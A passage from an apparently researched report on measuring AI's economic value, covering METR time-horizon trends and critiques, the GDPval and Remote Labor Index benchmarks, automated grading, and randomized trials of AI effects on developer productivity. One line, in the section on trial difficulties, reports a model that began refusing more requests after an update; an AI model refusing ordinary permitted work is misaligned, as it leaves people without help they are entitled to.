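The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and treats the result as exact even when there were only a few of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Kwa and colleagues had also trusted the slope of their results more than any single horizon, because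 an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon together.

The graph may understate how fast horizons have grown. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't published the necessary data. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, which adds to the doubt.

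### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Every doubling of task length takes up the same space on METR's graph, whether from two minutes to four or from 16 hours to 32. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling also makes tasks harder for models by the same amount. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line, and their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

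They don't dispute the exponential trend. They gave each model a general ability score, and the rescaled scores almost exactly reproduced METR's graph. But the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where the older suite had no tasks, and an extrapolation from 27 hours to 270 hours falls almost entirely in that range.

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. Saying how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. For some problems, such as scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few matters far more than making those successes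 frequent.

Lewis is right that a tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a model ten times as capable, let alone ten times as useful. But a forecast that agents will complete half of all 100-hour software tasks by some date can be tested without a scale of capability, by collecting such tasks and counting how many the agents complete.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, which most work lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is METR's best answer to the objection that its tasks are too clean, though only a partial one, because even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic score.

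The differences are larger outside software. In a 2025 comparison across fields, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, than for software. At that ratio, 27 hours of software work corresponds to 16 to 40 minutes of visual computer use, although the gap may have changed since. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried video-understanding tasks, the time a task took humans was a poor guide to whether models succeeded.

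The rapid pace of recent progress may also be limited to tasks whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can score answers in these fields automatically, so they can train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Data from inside AI companies give a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, with success ranging from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for complex inference code. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

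The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's graph. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives OpenAI's figure as about 16 minutes and Google's as about 9 minutes.

Some of this gap may have causes other than messiness. Naam derived the METR side of the comparison from a general index of capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The researchers also know their own code, and familiarity alone made a 5- to 18-fold difference in METR's small comparison. The companies' figures are still the better starting point for a forecast of hours saved, since it hardly matters there whether agents fall short because the work is messy or because the people are fast.

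### Other curves through the same points

A straight line on METR's graph is one of several possible forecasts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Using models released up to November 2025, they estimated that the curve passed its inflection point, after which its rise slows, on 6 June 2025. The curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's line.

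That comparison makes the S-curve look better than it should. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for short and long horizons. Ge and colleagues fit the raw horizons, so the few longest ones have the most influence on the result, and they acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

The curve quickly failed as a prediction. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point, which this one placed in mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of around two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the data ended, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't offering a forecast and only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

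Their second model has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason. Each curve levels off, but their product can look exponential as long as new techniques keep replacing those whose gains are fading. If progress works this way, the trend will continue only if new techniques keep arriving, and a curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether they will. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point with four models that fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

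*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand as fast. November's rate shows no sign of this yet.

Growth could also speed up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed to AI doing AI research, but Anthropic had much of the evidence redacted. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after a year would be about 390 hours instead of 270.

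### Scoring a forecast

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th percentile was about 40.

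By March the forecast looked far too cautious. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6 as the reason, which came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also completed well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December.

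METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median forecast that Cotra later gave up on, but the two numbers come from different task suites. At METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months, the 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to almost 70 hours by November. Either growth was slower than the trend, or the new, harder suite gives lower horizons than the old one would have. The second seems more likely, in which case Cotra's revised view in March may also have been right.

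## Benchmarks built from paid work

METR's tasks are nearly all in software, and a computer scores them. Two benchmarks from 2025 instead draw on paid work from many fields and have people judge the results. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, experts compare an AI model's work with a professional's. In the *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, evaluators decide whether a client would accept an agent's version of a whole freelance project.

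### Single tasks and whole projects

OpenAI picked 44 mostly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to turn a price list and a client's request into a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

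Another expert then compares two unlabelled versions, one by an AI model and one by a professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Removing the labels doesn't fully hide the author, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the best score in February 2026 at 74%, by GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

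These judgments are noisy. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's work that had lost the original comparison, they favored the AI's version in 23% of their ratings.

Most of the Index's 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers bought each job's brief, input files and finished work for an average of $41. In one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

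Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They aren't the original clients, and they spend about 11 minutes on each project. Manus, the best of the first agents tested, completed 2.5% of projects. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were worth about half the average.

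Claude Fable 5 had the best score as of July 2026, at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

| | *GDPval* | *Remote Labor Index* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts from their own work | Mostly freelance projects already sold |
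| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's version or calls a tie | Evaluators think a client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Better models account for only part of the Index's rise. The first agents had one hour per project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as $30. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, $50 to $150, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Still, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with a larger budget but an otherwise similar setup. The sample is also small. A score of 15.8% corresponds to about 38 projects, and if the Index's projects were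 a random sample of such work, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 20%.

Both later scores predate GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. Current agents would therefore probably do better on the Index too.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on *GDPval* and 4% on the Index. The Index's projects are four times as long, but length can't explain much of the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Index doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises. Agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. For the same reason, nobody can sensibly calculate a time horizon from the Index. Length may still matter for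 office work, since AI models won less often on longer tasks in *GDPval*.

File formats explain more, because AI systems are better at text than at video or 3D models, and the Index has many projects that involve video or 3D models. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval.

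These formats are also hard for an agent to check. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a client would have noticed on opening it. Checking helps with office documents too. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to convert its pages to images and inspect them, and gave it other instructions on formatting.

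Neither benchmark gives partial credit in its main score, so a whole project is more likely to fail because it has more parts that can go wrong. If an agent gets each part right 90% of the time, independently, it will get everything right in 73% of three-part tasks but only 4% of thirty-part projects. Those figures are close to the two benchmarks' scores in February, although the parts of real work vary in difficulty and are not independent. The benchmarks also apply different standards. A flawed document can win in *GDPval* if the expert prefers it to the professional's version, whereas the Index also requires work that a client would accept.

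Both benchmarks give the agent everything it needs, so missing context probably explains little of the difference between them. It matters more for the difference between either benchmark and a job. When OpenAI cut its prompts to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it was being asked to do. Brand and Burnham describe a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, in which agents do two-hour tasks from banking, consulting and law using folders full of irrelevant files. The best score in February was 30%. However, the tasks are hard partly because the developers revised them to be harder for AI.

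### When an AI model does the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an automated judge. The judge opened both versions in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers tuned it to match the human verdicts on four older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time overall, and then tried it on two new models.

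| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. It has the same trouble operating professional software as the agents it grades, and the faults in newer agents' work are harder to see. An automated score can therefore rise faster than the share of work that clients would accept.

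OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. A grader can come this close to the human rate and still score one kind of model too highly.

### How much work the benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks test a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which mathematics, coding and similar topics received 39.7% of benchmarking effort, although the related occupations hold 3.5% of US jobs. *GDPval* is much broader but still covers under 5% of occupations. It covers a larger share of pay because OpenAI chose occupations with high total wages, which add up to $3 trillion a year.

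Both benchmarks leave out work that is hard to package as files. The Index has no tutoring, team management or other work that involves talking to the client. *GDPval* leaves out physical work, proprietary software and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge. If these are the parts of a job that AI does worst, even a perfect score would overstate how much of the job it could do.

Wan and colleagues built tests for all 2,087 work activities in the US Department of Labor's catalogue. They used real chatbot requests where they could find them and had an AI model write the rest. For the occupations that *GDPval* also covers, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.67. The new questions cost under $1,000 instead of more than $500,000.

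They also estimated how much time chatbots could save. They had an AI model play a worker, split each task into steps, and estimate how long each step would take with and without a chatbot. For a restaurant host taking reservations, this method predicts a time saving of 0–25%, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can do little with the waiting list. An older method, which scores tasks against a list of AI capabilities, predicts 80–100%. Across the economy, the step-by-step method predicts that workers in 47% of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks, compared with 69% by the older method. The lower figure seems more believable, but nobody timed real workers, and agents with access to a firm's systems could save more time than chatbots.

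In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake for a benchmark to cover the whole economy. They test only a few fields, such as chip design and finance, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from them. The best model scores 12%. Testing only these fields makes sense for forecasting AI companies' sales, but forecasting hours saved across the economy also requires information about the government offices and insurers they leave out.

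### Whether a high score means automation is near

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are poor leading indicators of job automation. By February, GPT-5.2 had matched experts on *GDPval*, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch attributes this mismatch to the need for tests that run quickly and automatically, which favours clean tasks with a clear end.

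The muted effects are weak evidence for this, because a leading indicator is supposed to move first and firms can take years to adopt a new tool. Automatic scoring wasn't the problem either, since human experts grade *GDPval*. Epoch's point about clean tasks is better supported, and Brand and Burnham, who also wrote for Epoch, take a similar view. They expect higher scores to bring real benefits, but mainly by moving people from doing tasks to delegating and checking them.

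Epoch's alternative is for people to pick three tasks from their own work, spend some time getting AI to do them, and record what goes wrong. The article's author tried this with three tasks:

| Task | What happened in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web page for an economic model | It worked, but with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
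| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to two websites | The agent copied the text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The last task takes a person about two hours and needs no expertise, so a benchmark of professional skill would probably leave it out. The method finds such obstacles with little effort. But it relies on one person's taste and skill with AI, and three tasks are far too few to support a forecast for an occupation. It would be more useful if many people in each field used it and repeated the same tasks every few months. The author also expected that after AI learned these tasks, the job would shift to tasks AI still couldn't do.

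Larger studies give some support to following benchmark trends. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. AI's abilities improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's researchers linked benchmark gains to faster growth in business use, which is a closer measure of output than a benchmark score, though still not a direct one.

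### Predicting the effects of a plan

Doing a task well is different from knowing which task is worth doing. In July 2025, for example, Australia's Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and use an AI voice bot instead. The union then reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed its decision. To plan well, an agent must predict the effects of such changes, and *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this.

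One benchmark simulated call centres at 14 fictional banks, using real call records from 1999 to 2003. Each AI model read management reports, chose a plan, and then forecast the effects of a fixed list of changes, such as cutting staff or adding a voice bot. The simulator ran every plan on the same calls, so no plan could do better by luck.

Seven of the nine ranked models chose plans that cut costs by 5–7% on average, counting the cost of lost and repeat calls. At one bank, the finance team wanted to cut payroll by 10%. GPT-6 Astra found that nearly 16,000 weekday calls had come in between 9 p.m. and midnight, when nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and morning peaks, and declined to promise the payroll cut. In half of its runs, Astra's plan beat the best plan found by a computer search limited to 540 evaluations.

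The models were worse at predicting how big an effect would be. On average, they all got the direction of every effect right, but expected a voice bot to raise repeat calls about five times as much as it did in the simulator. They also expected offering callbacks to shorten waits by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but in the simulator it shortened them by 0.2 seconds. An agent that makes errors like these may choose a change that costs more than it saves. No model explicitly recommended making no change, even at the two banks where no available plan reliably helped.

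Siddiqui and Perera had to assume how voice bots and other AI tools would affect calls, so the simulator's figures aren't facts about real call centres. The models had also read sales material that exaggerated some of the benefits. As a check, the researchers tested 12 models on 33 real changes at organisations, with identifying details disguised. The models' ranking closely matched the one from the simulator, with a correlation of 0.92 and a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92. This is a good reason to use the benchmark to choose between models, but it doesn't show that the best model's forecasts are accurate enough to act on.

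### How to discount a score

A forecaster should first find out whether people or an AI model graded the work. If a model did, the Center for AI Safety's results suggest dividing a new model's score by two or three until people have checked a sample. A correction that fits one generation of models may fail on the next, as the tuning of the AI judge in those results did.

The next step is to turn the score into time, using OpenAI's averages of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an attempt. If 74% of attempts are good enough to use and people redo the rest, a task takes

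109 + 0.26 × 404 = 214 minutes

on average, a speed-up of 1.9. Real assignments are less complete than the benchmark's, however. If missing context lowers the success rate to 50%, the speed-up falls to 1.3. And if such tasks make up 30% of a job, the whole job gets only 1.16 times as fast in the first case and 1.07 times as fast in the second. The 50% and the 30% are guesses here. A firm can replace them by recording how its staff spend their time and trying the agent on a sample of their actual work.

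Scores on the Index need a smaller discount because projects are already graded on whether a client would accept the work. If an agent completes 15.8% of projects, and these are about as long as the others, it saves at most 15.8% of the hours. That makes the work at most 1.19 times as fast, before counting the time people spend checking the agent's output.

The same score may be too pessimistic for an assistant. When experts re-rated GPT-5's losing work in *GDPval*, only about 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. But about 3% were catastrophic, for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and the calculation above leaves out the harm done when one of those is missed.

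## Controlled experiments with people using AI

To convert a benchmark score into hours saved, forecasters must guess how long people spend briefing an AI system, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Controlled experiments avoid this guess by timing people who work with and without AI.

Random assignment lets researchers separate an agent's effect from differences between the people who use it. Suppose an accounts department offers an agent to any clerk who wants it, and the volunteers clear invoices 30% faster than everyone else. The agent may have helped, or the fastest clerks may have volunteered. If a coin flip decides who gets the agent, any other difference between the groups is due to chance, which matters less as more clerks take part. Researchers can also flip the coin for each invoice, so that every clerk works both with and without the agent. Benchmarks have no such comparison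 group, so they show whether an agent can do a task but not how much time it saves a person.

### Early trials of assistants

The early trials in programming tested assistants that help with single steps. In one, developers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types, finished in 56% less time, a 2.3-fold speed-up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, note that this task suited AI unusually well because the developers could see the tests their code had to pass and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. In another trial with assigned tasks, AI reduced completion time by only 21%.

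A much larger trial covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks on average. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well got little or no speed-up, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft, but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

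Pull requests are an awkward measure of productivity, because a developer can split the same work into more of them. Other measures have problems too, and researchers rarely agree on which to use. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity across studies of coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. They think assistants can help, but no simple conclusion holds across settings. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, write that some field experiments found a significant rise in merged pull requests and others found no significant change.

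A reasonable starting estimate is that AI help with single steps raises a programmer's output by 0 to 25% on ordinary work, and by much more on small, self-contained tasks. Becker and colleagues note that trials outside software have also found substantial gains, and that less experienced workers tend to benefit more.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR therefore tested experienced developers instead. They recruited 16 from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

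Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and feature requests, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Because developers listed the issues before the coin flip, they could not seem more productive by splitting up the work afterwards. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

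The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 issues, 136 of them with AI allowed, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. An issue that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this.

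Every group of forecasters had expected the opposite result. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts read a detailed description of the trial before making their forecasts, and METR paid them more for accuracy.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers, before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
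| Developers, after the work | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would be about 40 percentage points from what the experts expected.

The developers' estimate afterwards is harder to excuse, since they had just spent many hours doing the work. They were fairly good at telling long issues from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Forecasters should therefore discount self-reported speed-ups heavily, although one small trial can't show by how much.

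### Why AI slowed them down

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, using the screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between subsets of issues. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell for the other ten. The trial was too small to test the explanations properly, so even the five with supporting evidence are only informed guesses.

The most convincing explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their code too well to need help. AI has to succeed often enough to make up for the time spent briefing it and checking its work, and each success saves less time when the developer is already fast. Suppose briefing and checking take 15 minutes per issue. If a newcomer would need two hours to fix the issue by hand, AI has to succeed only one time in eight. If an experienced developer could fix it in 20 minutes, AI has to succeed three times in four.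 The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also slowed down more on issues they knew well.

The other likely causes are that AI did worse in such large and complex projects, where much of the important knowledge isn't written down, that its output was unreliable, and that developers expected too much of it. Those high expectations may be why they kept using it when they were free to stop. In a later talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) added that the parts of a job often depend on each other. If AI writes the first half and a person writes the second, the person must first work out what the AI did, and might be quicker doing both.

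Critics often attribute the slowdown to inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues leave this possibility open, but developers who had used Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Hourly pay is a weaker objection because, although it may have given developers little reason to hurry, it applied equally with and without AI.

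The trial and the benchmarks of the time used different standards for success, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Coding benchmarks typically use automatic tests, while a project's maintainers also care about documentation, style and whether others can build on the code. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Becker suggests that developers might need 95–99% of an AI system's output to be correct before they can accept it without much checking. The trial didn't measure such a threshold, but if Becker's estimate is close to correct, a model could improve on a benchmark for years before it saved an expert any time.

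The slowdown was measured among people with unusual expertise using early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable systems to speed up the same developers, and thought newcomers to a project might already be gaining a lot.

### A second trial and the tasks it missed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published these estimates in February 2026:

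| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates correspond to speed-up factors of 1.22 for the returning developers and 1.04 for the new ones, and both intervals are consistent with no effect. METR considers these estimates a poor guide to the true effect and probably too low.

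Some developers refused to take part in METR's experiment because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept this condition. Those who refused probably included many of the developers who gained most from AI.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has one such issue and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a 1.9-fold speed-up. If the developer withholds the 20-hour issue, the trial records 18 hours both ways and shows no effect.

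That example is extreme, and METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Agents also made task time harder to measure, because people did other work while the agents ran. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 50 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes 70 minutes from start to finish, a speed-up of 0.86, but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, a speed-up of 3. Some participants said they had trouble reporting their time in such cases, and METR doesn't trust the timings of those who ran several agents at once.

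METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, given the direction of the bias and what the participants told METR. How much more is unknown, because the people who could estimate it are developers like those who misjudged their own speed in the first trial.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR avoided the refusals in a pilot later in 2026 by giving everyone AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. Each person had eight hours of active working time, which avoids the confusion over how to count time when only the agent is working.

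People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares the newer model with the older one, so the speed-up over working without AI depends on how Opus 4.6 affected people's speed. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them only 1.4 times as fast.

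A single task is also limited evidence for a forecast. A script's speed is easy to measure, and AI has improved fastest on tasks with easily checked results. The ratio may also depend on the deadline, because the first improvements to a slow script are usually the easiest. The models might have looked more alike after one hour than after eight. The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that newer models nearly double researchers' speed.

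### Why working without AI is a difficult comparison

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects human performance. Several of the problems the experts described will get worse as AI spreads.

Working without AI is becoming harder to define. Search engines and code editors now have AI built in, and METR's first trial let developers use search engines even when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. People in the comparison group can also cheat. One expert said that patients in a drug trial who don't get the drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere, whereas almost anyone can open a chatbot. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, or let participants admit to cheating without penalty and then exclude their data. But participants always know whether they have AI, so their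 expectations can affect how they work.

The AI system can change during the trial. One team noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. Even if the model stays the same, people get better at using it. Several newer models may also be out by the time the results are published. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day or so, but they have to recruit new participants for a new trial.

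Cost is another difficulty, because the comparison becomes more expensive as agents save more time. The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for every new model. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would take 80 hours without AI. If all 50 tasks took that long, paying people the same hourly rate to do them without AI would cost $800,000.

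The post proposes estimating the unaided times instead of measuring them. This takes little work, and the same estimates could be used for many models, so comparisons between models would still be sound. But the headline speed-up would be only as accurate as the estimates, and in METR's first trial even people who knew the code very well misjudged how AI changed their working times.

### Designs that could replace it

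Comparing each new model with an older one, as in METR's pilot, keeps the random assignment and gives people little reason to refuse. In principle, researchers could multiply the results from successive pairs of models to track progress over years. But the errors would compound, and the tasks would have to change as they became too easy for the models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also argues that no experiment with assigned tasks can show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs.

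METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that people would accept working without AI for a while. This would probably reduce selection effects, though a short experiment can't capture projects that last for weeks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers could no longer withhold single tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the estimates would be noisier because people differ so much in speed.

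A phased rollout may be the most promising design for forecasting gains in ordinary work. Companies often give a new tool to some staff before others. If they chose the order at random, the people still waiting would form a comparison group at little extra cost, and nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this an underused opportunity.

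Microsoft's introduction of coding agents in early 2026 shows how such a trial might go wrong. The company first gave Claude Code to certain divisions and individuals, who were not chosen at random. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that use of another agent, Copilot CLI, spread between coworkers. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. Coworkers also share code and advice, so engineers without the agent could benefit indirectly, which would make its effect look smaller. Randomizing whole teams would reduce this problem, but a company has far fewer teams than engineers, so the estimate would be less precise. And because these engineers already had Copilot in their editors, even a perfect trial would have measured the benefit of adding an agent to an assistant rather than the benefit of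 AI over unaided work.

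## Observing AI agents in use

Data on AI agents in use cover projects too large for any trial, but they come mostly from people who wanted an agent. They also don't show how long the same work would have taken without one, so researchers have to estimate that time, and the results depend heavily on how they do it.

### Two very large rewrites

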